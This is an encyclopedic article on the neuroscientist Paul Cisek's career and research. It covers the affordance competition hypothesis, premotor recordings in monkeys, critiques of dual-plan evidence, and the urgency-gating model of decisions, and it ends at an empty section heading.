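# Paul Cisek: career, research and major publications

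## Training and appointments: from computer science to a laboratory in Montreal

Paul Cisek is a computational neuroscientist and a full professor in the Department of Neuroscience at the Université de Montréal. He studies how the brain chooses and controls movements, using mathematical models, recordings from monkeys' brains, and experiments with human volunteers. He is best known for the affordance competition hypothesis, his proposal that the brain specifies several possible actions in parallel and lets them compete until one wins. In the usual textbook account, by contrast, the brain makes a decision before it plans a movement. In his later work, he studies how the passing of time pushes people and animals to commit to a choice, and what neuroscientists can learn about the brain from the order in which nervous systems evolved.

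### Microsoft and Boston University

Cisek, a native of Poland, moved to the United States as a child and trained in computer science and artificial intelligence, according to the biography attached to his talk *The neurophysiology of affordances*. In *Mac Shine and Paul Cisek*, an episode of the podcast Stimulating Brains, he told the neuroscientist Andreas Horn that he had held a number of jobs as an undergraduate, spent about a year at Microsoft, and was all set to become a programmer. He left because he had always been drawn to science. He said he doesn't regret the decision, though he does regret the money and has worked out what his stock options would now be worth.

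He enrolled at Boston University for a doctorate in computational neuroscience under Stephen Grossberg and Daniel Bullock. Grossberg had argued for decades that the brain should be treated as a dynamical system, a set of continuously changing quantities that act on one another and can be described with differential equations. Cisek told Stimulating Brains that he came to think this way himself. He also traces much of his interest in evolution to his two supervisors. Bullock's writing gives some idea of what he would have heard. In *Cortical Models for Movement Control*, Bullock (2000) presented deliberation as an ability animals gained when a variable delay came between stimulus and response, giving them time to compare alternatives before acting.

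A third Boston professor, Ennio Mingolla, introduced him to ecological psychology, the school of the perception psychologist James Gibson. Its central term is the affordance, an opportunity for action that an animal's surroundings offer it. A gap in a hedge, for example, is an affordance for a fox but not for a cow, which can't fit through it. Cisek has called ecological psychology the more philosophical grounding for the rest of his work. In 2020, he listed Gibson's *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* first among the books he recommended to listeners of the podcast Brain Inspired.

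He took from these teachers a contrast between information processing and closed-loop control that runs through nearly everything he has written since. On the information-processing view, the brain first perceives, then thinks and decides, then plans and executes a movement. In closed-loop control, an action changes what the animal senses, and what it senses guides the next action. Cisek's example is a driver who turns the wheel to keep the car on course. Each turn changes the view through the windscreen, and the new view guides the next turn. Cisek (2025) argued in the abstract of a Harvard talk, *Rethinking Brain Mechanisms in the Light of Evolution*, that recordings fit the information-processing view badly, because functions that should be in one place appear all over the brain and functions that should be separate appear together. He says most neurophysiologists still interpret their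 data according to that view. Mixed activity is evidence against a strict division into stages, though a looser version with overlapping stages could probably accommodate much of it.

### The reaching model

Cisek's main project with Grossberg and Bullock was a model of how the brain controls arm reaching. It extended a scheme his supervisors had published a decade earlier.

When a person reaches for a cup, the speed of the hand rises and falls in a smooth bell-shaped curve, and the curve keeps roughly the same shape for short and long reaches. One explanation is that the brain computes the whole path in advance. Bullock and Grossberg (1988), in *Neural Dynamics of Planned Arm Movements*, argued that it has no need to. In their model, which they named VITE (for Vector Integration to Endpoint), the brain supplies only a target position and a "GO" signal that sets the overall speed. The path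 then emerges from two equations, which apply to each group of muscles:

dV/dt = α(−V + T − P)

dP/dt = G · [V]⁺

Here T is the target position, P is the present position that the brain is commanding, and V is the difference between them. α sets how quickly V keeps up with changes in T and P. [V]⁺ equals V when V is positive and zero otherwise; the opposing muscle handles differences in the other direction. G is the GO signal. The remaining distance, multiplied by G, drives the command toward the target, and this drive weakens as the distance shrinks.

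If the target is 10 cm away, V closely tracks the remaining distance, and G stays at 2 per second, the hand starts moving at 20 cm per second and slows continuously. After t seconds it has moved 10 × (1 − e^(−2t)) cm, which is about 6.3 cm at half a second and 8.6 cm at one second.

With a constant gain, however, the hand would start at top speed, which no real arm does. Bullock and Grossberg therefore let G grow during the reach. If G climbs steadily from zero to 4 per second at the half-second mark, the hand has again covered 6.3 cm by then, but it has started from rest, peaked at about 17 cm per second after roughly a third of a second, and begun to slow. The speed curve is bell-shaped because a growing signal multiplies a shrinking difference. In their simulations, a GO signal that rose slowly at first and then faster best matched human data.

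Because all the muscles share the same multiplier, G, each covers the same fraction of its distance in the same time. A muscle that must shorten by four units therefore finishes at the same time as one that must shorten by two. Raising G makes the reach faster without changing its direction. When G is zero, the arm stays still even if T and V are in place, so the brain can hold a movement ready and release it later. Bullock later proposed that the GO signal comes from the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex involved in selecting and invigorating actions. He suggested that they normally block the pathways to movement and open the one for the chosen action.

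Bullock and Grossberg relied heavily on recordings from single neurons, which researchers make by lowering a fine electrode into the brain until it picks up the electrical pulses of one cell. Apostolos Georgopoulos, John Kalaska and their colleagues had made such recordings in the motor cortex of monkeys trained to reach for lights. A typical cell fired most for reaches in one direction, its preferred direction, and less the further the reach turned from it. Bullock and Grossberg identified these cells with V because their activity built up quickly and then declined as the hand moved.

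They also used the model to explain an odd result from a 1981 experiment by Georgopoulos, Kalaska and Joe Massey. When the experimenters switched off one target light and lit another a fraction of a second later, the monkey's hand changed course without pausing and moved toward the second target up to three times faster than normal. In the model, this happens because the GO signal has already grown by the time the second target appears, so it multiplies the new difference at close to full strength. In a simulation in which the target came on about 300 milliseconds after the GO signal, peak speed more than doubled.

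The 1988 scheme used P both as the command sent to the muscles and as the brain's estimate of where the arm is. This was a weakness, because the two differ as soon as something pushes the arm or weighs it down. In 1998 Cisek and his supervisors published two papers that separated them. *A cortico-spinal model of reaching and proprioception under multiple task constraints* (Cisek, Grossberg and Bullock, 1998) dealt mainly with behaviour. *Cortical Networks for Control of Voluntary Arm Movements Under Variable Force Conditions*, a companion paper with Bullock as first author, dealt with the neurons.

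In Bullock's summary of the new circuit, the brain estimates the arm's position by correcting a copy of its outgoing command with signals from the muscle spindles, which sense stretch. The model subtracts this perceived position from the target, whereas the older model subtracted the command itself. A return connection lets the command follow the arm when an outside force moves it. Another group of cells adds force to compensate for loads, so a person can press against an obstacle and still sense correctly where the hand is.

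Cisek, Grossberg and Bullock tested the behavioural model against situations in which people's arm movements go wrong. In the technical-report version of the paper (1996), they reported that the model reproduced the errors people make when Coriolis forces, such as those in a rotating room, push the moving hand sideways. It also reproduced the effects of vibrating a tendon. Vibration excites the muscle's spindles as if the muscle were longer than it is. If the muscle is one that stretches during the reach, the arm seems to be further along than it is, so the difference between target and perceived position reaches zero too early and the hand stops short, as it does in experiments. The model's control also changes with speed. Slow movements are corrected along the way by feedback about position, while fast ones depend mainly on the outgoing command, which compensates for the expected forces.

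For the companion paper, the group matched parts of the circuit to six types of neuron in area 4 (the primary motor cortex) and area 5 (a neighbouring region of the parietal lobe), many of them known from Kalaska's recordings. The simulated activity resembled the real activity in each case. This is respectable evidence, but it is weaker than it may look because the modellers knew the firing patterns beforehand. Bullock also acknowledged that the circuit went beyond the known anatomy in specifying which type of cell connects to which. Finding out whether the brain works this way would take new recordings.

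### Learning to record

Cisek had not expected to make such recordings himself. He went to Montreal because Kalaska had become "kind of a hero" to him, a scientist he thought was always doing the experiment that somebody ought to do. Kalaska and Stephen Scott, his co-supervisors, taught him experimental neuroscience, and the quality of the data won him over.

In the Stimulating Brains interview, Cisek gave two practical reasons for continuing to do experiments. A modeller who has only models becomes attached to them, he said, but having data makes it easier to be wrong because the data remain a contribution even when the theory fails. He also said that it is hard to persuade someone else to spend five years testing your idea. Working on real brains, he added, taught him some humility about how complicated they are.

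The sources disagree on where Cisek did the first part of this training. Neurotree's *Paul Cisek*, an entry in an online family tree of neuroscientists, lists him with Scott at Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario, from 1996 to 1998, and with Kalaska in Montreal from 1998. Cisek remembers Scott as being in Montreal at the time. Queen's University's *Alumni Index*, a list of former members of Scott's laboratory, gives Cisek's dates as December 1996 to June 1998 and lists Kalaska as co-supervisor throughout. No student on that list started before 1998. Most likely, Scott worked in Montreal first, and Neurotree's contributors filed Scott's whole career under the university where he later settled. If so, Cisek moved only once, from Boston to Montreal, and stayed there.

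Cisek's published biographies don't give the date of his doctorate, but the same list helps to estimate it. The technical report on the reaching model is dated November 1996 and his postdoctoral work began the next month, so he most likely finished in 1996.

With Kalaska, Cisek began studying the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd), a region of the frontal lobe that is active while reaching movements are chosen and prepared. Their experiments there provided the first evidence for his idea of competing actions. He acknowledges that his laboratory work looks a lot like the view he opposes, since a monkey sees a stimulus, makes a response, waits, and repeats this perhaps a hundred times. He argues that using this method does not commit him to that view, because a theory of parallel, closed-loop control can still predict what will happen in an artificial task.

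In the example Cisek gave Stimulating Brains, another group, led by Anders Ledberg, placed electrodes across the brains of monkeys deciding whether to release a lever. As he recalled the result, information about the stimulus spread through almost the whole brain within about 50 milliseconds. Roughly 100 milliseconds later, activity reflecting the decision appeared nearly everywhere at once, and in some visual areas later than in premotor cortex. A strict sequence from seeing to deciding to moving would not produce that order.

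### The Montreal laboratory

Cisek's biographies give no year for his faculty appointment at the Université de Montréal. He was running a group by 2006, when Thomas Michelet, his earliest postdoctoral researcher with a recorded date on Neurotree, arrived. David Thura, who worked with him on urgency in decisions, came in 2008 and stayed for ten years. Cisek's earlier papers from Montreal list his department as Physiology, and his later ones list it as Neuroscience.

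The rank given for him also varies by source. In April 2024, CIRCA's *Paul Cisek*, a profile on the site of a brain-research centre at the university, listed him as associate professor. A month later, SENSUM's *Paul Cisek*, on another of the university's sites, gave his title as "professeur titulaire", the French term for full professor. The notice for his March 2026 lecture at Queen's, *Brain Evolution and the Continuous Extension of Control*, matches the SENSUM page. The CIRCA profile was probably out of date.

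Work with monkeys is expensive, and Cisek has said that he could not do it without a full-time technician and would find it very hard to do alone. The university has usually had about five researchers doing such work, which he considers enough for them to support one another. Most of his funding has come from public bodies: the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, the Canada Foundation for Innovation, and Quebec's research funds for health and for nature and technology. The private EJLB Foundation has also supported him.

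In 2026 Cisek was recruiting jointly with Andrea Green, a colleague at the university with whom he had written about the neuroscience of natural behaviour in 2024. He advertised another position under the heading *Studies in the neuroscience of natural interactive behavior*, a subject much closer to his example of a driver at the wheel than to experiments in which a monkey repeats the same trial. Applications received before 6 March would be given preference.

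## How the brain prepares two reaches at once: the experiments with John Kalaska

In the experiments behind Cisek's best-known idea, he and Kalaska recorded from single neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex (PMd) while a monkey repeatedly moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to a target near the edge. The new element was a period of uncertainty on many trials, when the monkey saw two possible targets and had to wait to find out which was correct.

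### Two targets and a delayed cue

On these trials, two coloured cues appeared on opposite sides of the centre and then vanished, so the monkey had to remember which colour had been where. After a delay, a non-spatial cue showed the colour of the correct target but not its direction. The monkey then waited for a go signal before reaching.

Cisek and Kalaska first reported in 2002 that PMd activity could specify both reaches during the wait, and gave a fuller account in *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005). Of the task-related cells tuned to direction, 43% fired if either of the two targets lay near their preferred direction. Across the population, this produced two sustained signals at once, one for each possible reach. When the colour cue came, the signal for the correct target grew and the signal for the other shrank. The population's activity also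 predicted the monkey's choice when it chose wrongly, so the activity reflected what the monkey was about to do and not simply what the cue instructed.

Cisek and Kalaska reported in *Neural Mechanisms for Interacting with a World Full of Action Choices* (2010) that PMd cells responded to the positions of the two targets in about 70 milliseconds, and that their activity began to predict the choice in 110 to 130 milliseconds.

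Before the colour cue, PMd signalled both possible reach directions, even though it is the region that goes on to prepare and guide the movement. A strictly serial account did not predict this. On that account, the monkey would keep the two locations in a general-purpose memory separate from the motor system, use the colour cue to pick one, and only then start to plan a reach in PMd. The monkey could have done the task this way, but PMd would then not be expected to signal either direction before the cue.

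### The affordance competition hypothesis

In 2007 Cisek named his explanation the affordance competition hypothesis. It distinguishes two problems that animals constantly face, which are what to do (action selection) and how to do it (action specification). Cisek proposed that, at least in natural behaviour, the brain works on both at the same time, whereas traditional theories put selection first. Regions running from the visual cortex through the parietal lobe to the premotor cortex turn what the animal sees into several partly prepared movements. These inhibit one another, because an arm can't move in two directions at once. Other regions influence this competition without controlling it. For example, the prefrontal cortex supplies signals about rules and goals, and the basal ganglia help select one action while suppressing the others.

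Cisek had published a computational model of this competition in 2006. It contains layers of simulated neurons standing for the parietal cortex, the prefrontal cortex, three parts of PMd and the primary motor cortex. Within a layer, each neuron has a preferred direction. Neurons with similar preferences excite each other, and neurons with different preferences inhibit each other. The firing rate X of each neuron follows an equation of a type that Grossberg had used in 1973:

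dX/dt = −αX + (β − X)γE − XI + θ

E is the excitation reaching the neuron, I is the inhibition, and θ is random noise. α sets how fast activity decays, γ scales the excitation, and β is the highest rate the neuron can reach. Without noise, the rate settles at βγE / (α + γE + I).

A simplified example with round numbers shows how two options affect each other. If β is 100 spikes per second and α and γE are both 1, a group of cells on its own settles at 50 spikes per second. If a second group receives the same input, and each group receives inhibition equal to 0.04 times the other's rate, both settle at about 31. If the colour cue then doubles the excitation to one group, that group rises to 50 and the other falls to 25. This resembles what happened in PMd, where two signals were present until the cue strengthened one and weakened the other. In the full model, neurons with similar preferences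 also reinforce one another, so a small lead can grow until one peak dominates.

The distance between the targets also matters, because each target excites cells tuned to nearby directions as well as its own. Suppose the excitation around each target follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. If the targets are 120 degrees apart, the summed excitation is 1.0 at each target and only about 0.27 halfway between them, so there are two separate peaks, which compete. If they are 40 degrees apart, the sum is about 1.41 at each target but 1.60 halfway between, so the peaks have merged and the most active cells are those tuned to the midpoint. With this width, the peaks merge once the targets are 60 degrees apart or closer.

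If people's brains work this way, someone who has to start moving early should aim between two targets that are close together but commit to one of two that are far apart. Claude Ghez and his colleagues had found this pattern in 1997. People set off down the middle and then veered toward one target when the two were close together, but picked one at random and went straight to it when they were far apart. A model that treats the choices as abstract options, A and B, would not obviously produce this difference.

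However, the wiring of such models doesn't match the brain in every respect. In a standard model of this family, cells tuned at right angles to two opposite targets should fire least, because both peaks inhibit them. *Complementary encoding of priors in monkey frontoparietal network supports a dual process*, a study that gave monkeys advance information about which reach they would probably have to make, found instead that cells tuned to the unlikely target fired less than those tuned at right angles. This still looks like competition, but with inhibition directed at cells tuned to the competing target rather than at cells tuned to every other direction.

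### What the 2010 review added

The 2005 experiment dealt with one kind of movement and one brain region, but in their 2010 review, Cisek and Kalaska argued that the same principle could explain results from much of the brain. If a monkey sees a target but doesn't yet know whether to look at it or reach for it, cells become active in both a parietal area involved in eye movements and another involved in reaching. Once the monkey knows, or decides for itself, the area for the chosen movement becomes more active than the other. Premotor cells can reflect possible movements of both hands until the monkey learns which hand to use. Even when there is only one object, cells in a parietal area involved in grasping can represent several possible ways to grasp it.

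The review also addressed an old puzzle, which is that many premotor and parietal cells seem to encode first a stimulus and then a movement within a trial. Cisek and Kalaska suggested that these cells encode possible actions throughout. Their early activity would reflect the actions most strongly associated with what the animal sees, and their later activity would reflect slower information about which action is best. Cisek and Kalaska also described attention as an early stage of choosing between actions. In their view, the brain may have no single central module that makes decisions.

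Most of this evidence came from earlier experiments with other aims, so the review is stronger as an interpretation than as a test. Wang, Montanède and colleagues, including Kalaska, later examined PMd's role more closely. Monkeys judged which of two colours dominated a checkerboard and reached to the target of that colour. The target colours switched sides at random, so the experimenters could separate the colour judgement from the choice of reach. PMd activity varied with the choice of reach and the strength of the evidence for it, but depended little on the colour itself. This fits the idea that other regions send biases to PMd, and it means that the colour judgement, an important part of the decision, probably happens elsewhere.

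### Value and changes of plan

In a 2011 study in Cisek's laboratory, Alexandre Pastor-Bernier and Cisek offered a monkey reach targets worth different amounts of juice. The hypothesis predicts that a target's value should affect PMd activity only when another target competes with it. When two targets were on the screen, a cell's activity did depend on how valuable its target was relative to the other, but value made no difference when there was only one. The competition was also strongest when the targets were furthest apart, as the model predicts.

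In *Dorsal premotor cortex is involved in switching motor plans*, Pastor-Bernier, Tremblay and Cisek (2012) next tested whether the cells that take part in the first choice also handle a change of mind. They recorded from 327 PMd cells in one monkey. The border of each target showed whether it would probably yield one, two or three drops of juice. The least valuable targets had the thickest, most eye-catching borders, so that the experimenters could tell the effect of value from that of a conspicuous stimulus. When free to choose, the monkey took the better target 90% of the time. On a third of the two-target trials, one target disappeared at the go signal. When it was the better one, the monkey had to abandon the reach it had presumably prepared.

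Pastor-Bernier and colleagues focused on 52 cells whose activity had reflected relative value during the wait. Of these, 37 showed a statistically significant change when the plan changed, about 155 milliseconds after the go signal. The hand began to move at around 300 milliseconds, so the change can't have been a response to the movement. Cells tuned to the vanished target fell silent about as quickly as those tuned to the remaining one became active. The researchers concluded that the circuit that makes the first choice also revises it.

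When the monkey started early, its hand often headed for the place where the better target had been and then curved toward the remaining one. The 2006 model also produced early starts in the wrong direction once the researchers added a go signal, much like the GO signal in Bullock and Grossberg's reaching model. The signal grew steadily with time and multiplied the input from PMd to the primary motor cortex. If the simulated motor cortex crossed its threshold before the competition had settled, the movement started toward the missing target. In the monkey, however, the average PMd activity had changed about 150 milliseconds before movement even on the curved trials, so something besides the current balance in PMd must have helped determine the hand's initial direction.

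### One plan or two on a single trial

In the two-target task, the monkey could instead guess one target, plan a reach to it, and change the plan if the guess proves wrong. If it guesses left on some trials and right on others, an average over many trials will show activity for both directions even though the monkey never planned two reaches at once. Cisek and Kalaska recorded with single electrodes and had to combine many trials to get a clear signal.

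Cisek and Kalaska tested whether the monkeys were preparing both reaches or guessing one at random. For each cell, they measured how often its activity on trials with a target in or opposite its preferred direction exceeded its typical activity on trials with both targets at right angles to it. A monkey that guessed at random would plan toward the cell's preferred direction on about half of the trials, so the figure should be about 50%. It was much higher, as expected if the monkey prepared both reaches.

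*Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task* (Dekleva, Kording and Miller, 2018) showed that this test rules out random guesses but not biased ones. Suppose a monkey nearly always starts by planning a reach to the right. A cell tuned to the right will then be active on nearly every trial with a left and a right target, whichever one turns out to be correct, and will pass the test for two plans. A cell tuned to the left will be quiet on those trials and will tend to drop out of the analysis, because its activity no longer matches its preferred direction. When Dekleva and colleagues simulated a monkey with biased guesses and only one plan at a time, the test wrongly indicated two plans.

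They therefore implanted arrays of 96 electrodes in two monkeys and recorded from 108 to 154 neurons at the same time, which let them estimate the plan at each moment of a single trial. They first recorded the pattern of activity for each reach when the monkey saw only one target. They then compared the patterns on two-target trials with these and scored them from 0 to 1, with high scores for patterns that resembled both reaches. Nearly all one-target activity scored below 0.2. In simulations in which PMd held two plans, 84% of the activity scored above 0.2 for one monkey and 87% for the other. In the real two-target data, the figures were 6% and 3%.

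The monkeys also had the biases the objection requires. On average they favoured one target of each pair by about three to one, and some of these preferences changed between sessions. On the occasional trials when the monkeys could choose freely, the plan they had formed while waiting usually predicted where they went. When Dekleva and colleagues averaged their own data and applied the older test, they reproduced the older result, which looked like evidence for two plans.

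This objection is serious, and it applies to more than the 2005 experiment. The value study also relied on averages. A cell could fire more for the better of two targets because the monkey planned that reach on more trials. With a single target, this effect would disappear because the monkey would have only one reach to plan. The switching experiment shows that PMd revises a plan quickly, but a monkey that made one plan at a time would also have to revise it. The greater competition between distant targets is harder to explain this way, though not obviously impossible.

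The two tasks differed, however. In Montreal the monkeys had to remember two colours and their locations, and then use a colour to work out the direction. In the later task, the correct target reappeared and the time limits were loose, so the monkeys lost little by guessing. Dekleva and colleagues acknowledged that their monkeys may have adopted a simpler strategy. They also accepted that long training might teach PMd to hold two plans, but added that we would then learn less about ordinary decisions. The obvious way to settle the matter would be to make single-trial recordings from monkeys doing the original colour task.

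An earlier single-trial study, *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*, also suggests that monkeys plan one reach at a time. Most choices were quick and steady, with an occasional change of mind. Neither result shows that decisions happen outside the motor system. If PMd plans only one reach at a time, Cisek could still be right that choosing and planning share a circuit, but the claim that PMd prepares the alternatives in parallel would be hard to defend, at least for tasks like these.

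### Reaches that start in between

In some behavioural experiments, people have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct, and they often set off in a direction between the two. Supporters of parallel planning take this as the average of two competing plans. But people might instead be making a single plan to aim between the targets, because from there they can reach either one with a small correction.

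The Flanagan Lab, which studies human reaching, called the affordance competition hypothesis "influential, but largely untested" in *Decision-making in action*, a summary of its own work. Its researchers placed an obstacle so that a reach to one of the targets had to begin with a detour. The detour should shift people's initial aim to one side if they average the movements, but not if they average the positions of the targets. The lab's results favoured averaging of movements. The experiment is good evidence that people are working with movements and not just with places. It is weaker evidence against a single compromise plan, since a person making one would also have reason to allow for the obstacle.

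The recordings by Dekleva and colleagues don't resolve this question either, because their targets were always directly opposite each other, with no useful direction in between. *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex*, another study of monkeys, found that PMd cells tuned to directions the monkey did not choose were more active when it was less certain where to reach. Cells in the primary motor cortex did not show this effect. One of the paper's reviewers asked whether close options would appear in PMd as several peaks or as one averaged peak. In Cisek's model, close options merge into one peak, so it is hard to distinguish his account from a single compromise plan by the activity alone.

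In a more recent test, reported in *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* (2025), human volunteers took longer to start a reach when they had to choose between two targets than when they had only one. They were also better at cancelling the reach if a stop signal came, however late it arrived. The paper proposes that two competing actions weaken each other, so each takes longer to reach the threshold for movement and is easier to hold back. The simplified model above behaves this way, with 31 spikes per second for each of two competing actions and 50 for one action alone. But an ordinary decision that has to finish before planning begins could also produce these results, because anything that delays the start of a movement leaves more time to cancel it.

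## When to stop deliberating: the Montreal laboratory's work on urgency

An animal that is comparing possible actions eventually has to stop and move. In the experiments with Kalaska, the monkey waited for a go signal before reaching, so Cisek could learn little from them about how an animal commits on its own. He studied this question in his own laboratory, using tasks in which subjects choose when to act while the evidence for each option is still changing.

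### Adding up the evidence

The standard answer is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. Researchers usually test it with a cloud of dots on a screen. Most of the dots move at random, a few drift together, and the viewer has to report which way those few are going. In the model, the brain takes one noisy sample of the motion after another and adds them to a running total, x. The viewer decides when the total reaches a threshold, T:

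x(t) = b + ∫E dt, with a decision when x(t) = T

Here b is any initial leaning toward an option, and E is the evidence for it at each moment. A second, negative threshold stands for the other option.

In his Barcelona lecture *The neural mechanisms of dynamic decisions*, Cisek (2023) called this model a good foundation. Weak evidence makes the total climb slowly, so the model correctly predicts later and more variable decisions. When monkeys choose where to look, the activity of cells in one parietal area rises faster if the motion is stronger, but reaches a similar level just before the eyes move, whatever the motion's strength. The model also matches a statistical procedure that achieves a given accuracy in the shortest average time.

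Cisek's objections to keeping a running total of evidence mostly concern life outside the laboratory. If the evidence starts to favour the other option, the new evidence must cancel out the old before the total favours that option too. Adding up samples is also right only when each one brings something new. Much of what an animal sees at one moment it already saw the moment before, and counting the same information again doesn't make either option more likely to be correct.

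He also argues that animals should care about reward per unit of time more than about accuracy. He writes the reward rate as

R(t) = (p(t) · U − C) / (t + M + D)

where p(t) is the probability of success after deliberating for t seconds, U is the value of succeeding, C is the cost of trying, M is the time spent moving, and D is the delay before the next attempt. Suppose that trying costs nothing and p(t) is 1 − 0.5e^(−t), so that the animal starts at chance and improves with diminishing returns. If moving and waiting take 3 seconds together, the reward rate is highest when the animal decides after about 0.9 seconds, with 80% accuracy. If they take 6 seconds, it should deliberate for about 1.4 seconds and reach 88%.

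Cisek concludes that an animal should settle for less certainty as time passes. This follows only if some choices are harder than others, as they are in nature, so that slow progress is a sign of a hard choice. If all choices are equally hard, a constant threshold gives the best reward rate.

### The urgency-gating model

Cisek and two students, Geneviève Puskas and Stephany El-Murr, proposed their alternative in *Decisions in Changing Conditions* (2009). In its simplest form, the urgency-gating model is

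x(t) = F[E(t)] · u(t), with a decision when x(t) = T

F is a low-pass filter. It smooths out noise by averaging the evidence over roughly the last fraction of a second and discards anything older. The urgency signal, u(t), grows over time. Like the GO signal in Cisek's doctoral work, it multiplies another quantity, so urgency alone doesn't favour either option.

*Of monkeys and men* describes two common ways to make a decision easier to reach as time passes: lowering the threshold or multiplying the evidence by a growing signal. In this simple form they are equivalent, because F[E(t)] · u(t) reaches T exactly when F[E(t)] reaches T/u(t), which falls as u grows. *On the neural implementation of the speed-accuracy trade-off* treats the filter as an accumulator that leaks quickly, so a model that combines the filter with a growing signal differs from a leaky accumulator with a falling threshold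 mainly in how fast the evidence leaks away.

The two models are hard to tell apart when the evidence is constant. If E never changes and u(t) equals t, both give x = E · t. Nearly all experiments had used constant evidence, so the build-up of brain activity could have come from accumulation or from urgency.

The accumulator and urgency-gating models make different predictions when the evidence changes during a trial. Suppose the threshold is 2 and the evidence has a strength of 1 throughout one trial. On another trial, it has a strength of 3 for the first half-second and 1 afterwards. An accumulator reaches the threshold after 2 seconds on the first trial and after 1 second on the second, because it retains the stronger early evidence. If urgency equals t and the filter keeps only recent evidence, the urgency-gating model reaches the threshold after 2 seconds on both. On the second trial,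 its decision variable, x, is only about 1.5 at half a second, and the filter then discards the early evidence. When Cisek, Puskas and El-Murr gave human volunteers a task with changing evidence, the results fitted urgency gating better.

### The tokens task

The laboratory's main tool is a guessing game. Fifteen tokens start in a central circle and jump one by one, every 200 milliseconds, to a circle on the left or the right. The subject guesses which side will end up with more and may answer at any time before the last jump. *Hasty sensorimotor decisions rely on an overlap of broad and selective changes* describes a version in which people answer by pressing a key with the left or right index finger. The laboratory's monkeys answer by reaching to a target.

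The task's great advantage is that the experimenters can calculate the evidence after every jump. If N_R tokens are on the right, N_L are on the left and N_C remain in the centre, the probability that the right will win is

p = (N_C! / 2^N_C) · Σ 1 / (k! (N_C − k)!), summed from k = 0 to the smaller of N_C and 7 − N_L

Here k is the number of remaining tokens that go left. The right wins if the left ends with 7 or fewer.

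With 5 tokens on the right, 2 on the left and 8 to come, the right wins if at most 5 of the 8 go left. Of the 256 equally likely sequences, 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 + 56 = 219 meet this condition, so the probability is 219/256, or about 0.86. A lead of three makes a win more likely the later it occurs. The probability is about 0.81 at 3 to 0 and 15/16, or about 0.94, at 7 to 4.

The experimenters can also distinguish different kinds of trial. On easy trials, most of the early tokens go to the correct side. On ambiguous trials they stay nearly balanced, and on misleading trials most go to the wrong side before the balance shifts.

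David Thura, Ignasi Cos, Jessica Trung and Cisek reported in 2014 that two monkeys answered sooner on easy trials. The later the monkeys decided, the lower the probability of success they accepted, as the urgency-gating model predicts. For one monkey, the best-fitting urgency signal was u(t) = 1.00t − 0.52, with t in seconds. This signal rose from 0.48 at one second to 1.48 at two, so the monkey needed about a third as much evidence to commit at two seconds as at one.

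The researchers also varied how much time a quick guess saved. Once the monkey reached a target, the remaining tokens jumped every 50 milliseconds in "fast" blocks and every 150 milliseconds in "slow" ones. With ten tokens left, an answer saved 1.5 seconds in a fast block but only 0.5 in a slow one. The monkeys decided earlier and less accurately in the fast blocks. In the fitted model, urgency started higher in those blocks, and the two urgency signals converged as the trial went on.

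These results are good evidence for urgency, but they don't test the other half of the model, rapid forgetting. The tokens stay where they land, so a monkey that forgot everything older than a fifth of a second could still see the running total.

### Evidence in the cortex, urgency in the basal ganglia

Thura and Cisek recorded from PMd and the primary motor cortex while the monkeys did the task. They published the first results in *Deliberation and Commitment in the Premotor and Primary Motor Cortex during Dynamic Decision Making* (2014). In his Barcelona lecture, Cisek showed the average activity of 124 cells from PMd and 137 from the motor cortex. In both regions, the activity rose and fell with the evidence as the tokens jumped. For the same evidence, the cells also fired more late in a trial than early. Even when the evidence was evenly balanced, the firing rate climbed, and it was higher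 in fast blocks than in slow ones.

About 280 milliseconds before the hand moved, activity in PMd cells tuned to the chosen target peaked at a consistent level, while activity for the other target fell in the motor cortex. Thura and Cisek interpreted this as the moment of commitment. In work reported in 2020, they tested the idea by applying weak electrical pulses to both regions. Pulses shortly before the monkey's commitment delayed it, but pulses earlier in the deliberation had no significant effect. This is stronger evidence than the recordings alone that these regions take part in committing to a choice.

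Thura and Cisek next looked for the source of the urgency signal in the globus pallidus, a part of the basal ganglia. Its internal segment sends much of the basal ganglia's output to the rest of the brain. They stated their conclusion in the title of their 2017 *Neuron* paper, *The Basal Ganglia Do Not Select Reach Targets but Control the Urgency of Commitment*. Unlike the cortical cells, the pallidal cells did not follow the changing evidence for one target over the other during deliberation. Some fired more as time passed and others fired less, and their activity differed between fast and slow blocks. Their activity began to differ between the targets only around the time of commitment.

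This changed Cisek's theory, in which the basal ganglia had helped select the action. In the newer account, possible actions compete in the cortex, and the basal ganglia push the competition toward a conclusion. As one reach gains the advantage, the difference spreads from the cortex to the external and then the internal segment of the globus pallidus. Feedback from there strengthens the winning reach until the whole circuit settles on it.

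But the case against selection by the basal ganglia rests on fairly few cells. Cisek's averages for the globus pallidus come from 29 cells in each segment, and other parts of the basal ganglia may behave differently. The cortical results, like those of the two-target experiments, are averages over many trials, so they can't rule out the possibility that the monkey held one plan at a time and switched plans as the lead changed.

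Thura, Jean-François Cabana, Albert Feghaly and Cisek then analysed the recorded cells together to find the few shared patterns that explained most of the variation in their activity. The four largest corresponded to commitment, evidence, and the starting level and slope of urgency. Activity varied mainly with evidence in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, mainly with urgency in the globus pallidus, and with both in PMd and the motor cortex. The prefrontal average that Cisek showed came from only 25 cells, so the prefrontal cortex's role as the source of the evidence is the least well-supported part of this account.

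### Urgency in movement and illness

Urgency seems to affect movement as well as choice. In the 2014 behavioural study, monkeys reached faster the longer they had deliberated. This makes sense if an animal tries to maximise its reward rate, because it can make up for a slow decision by moving faster. A single signal from the basal ganglia could influence both choice and movement.

*The Urge to Decide and Act* (Carland, Thura and Cisek, 2019) extends this idea to differences between people, and suggests that some illnesses lie at the extremes of urgency. Too little urgency might explain the slow movements of Parkinson's disease and the loss of energy in some forms of depression. Too much might contribute to impulsive behaviour, including the gambling and similar problems that some Parkinson's patients develop on drugs that replace dopamine. Other researchers have found that people who move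 vigorously also tend to respond quickly, which is consistent with the proposal. But these illnesses affect much more than timing, and a proposal that covers so many of them is hard to test as a whole.

### The case for accumulation

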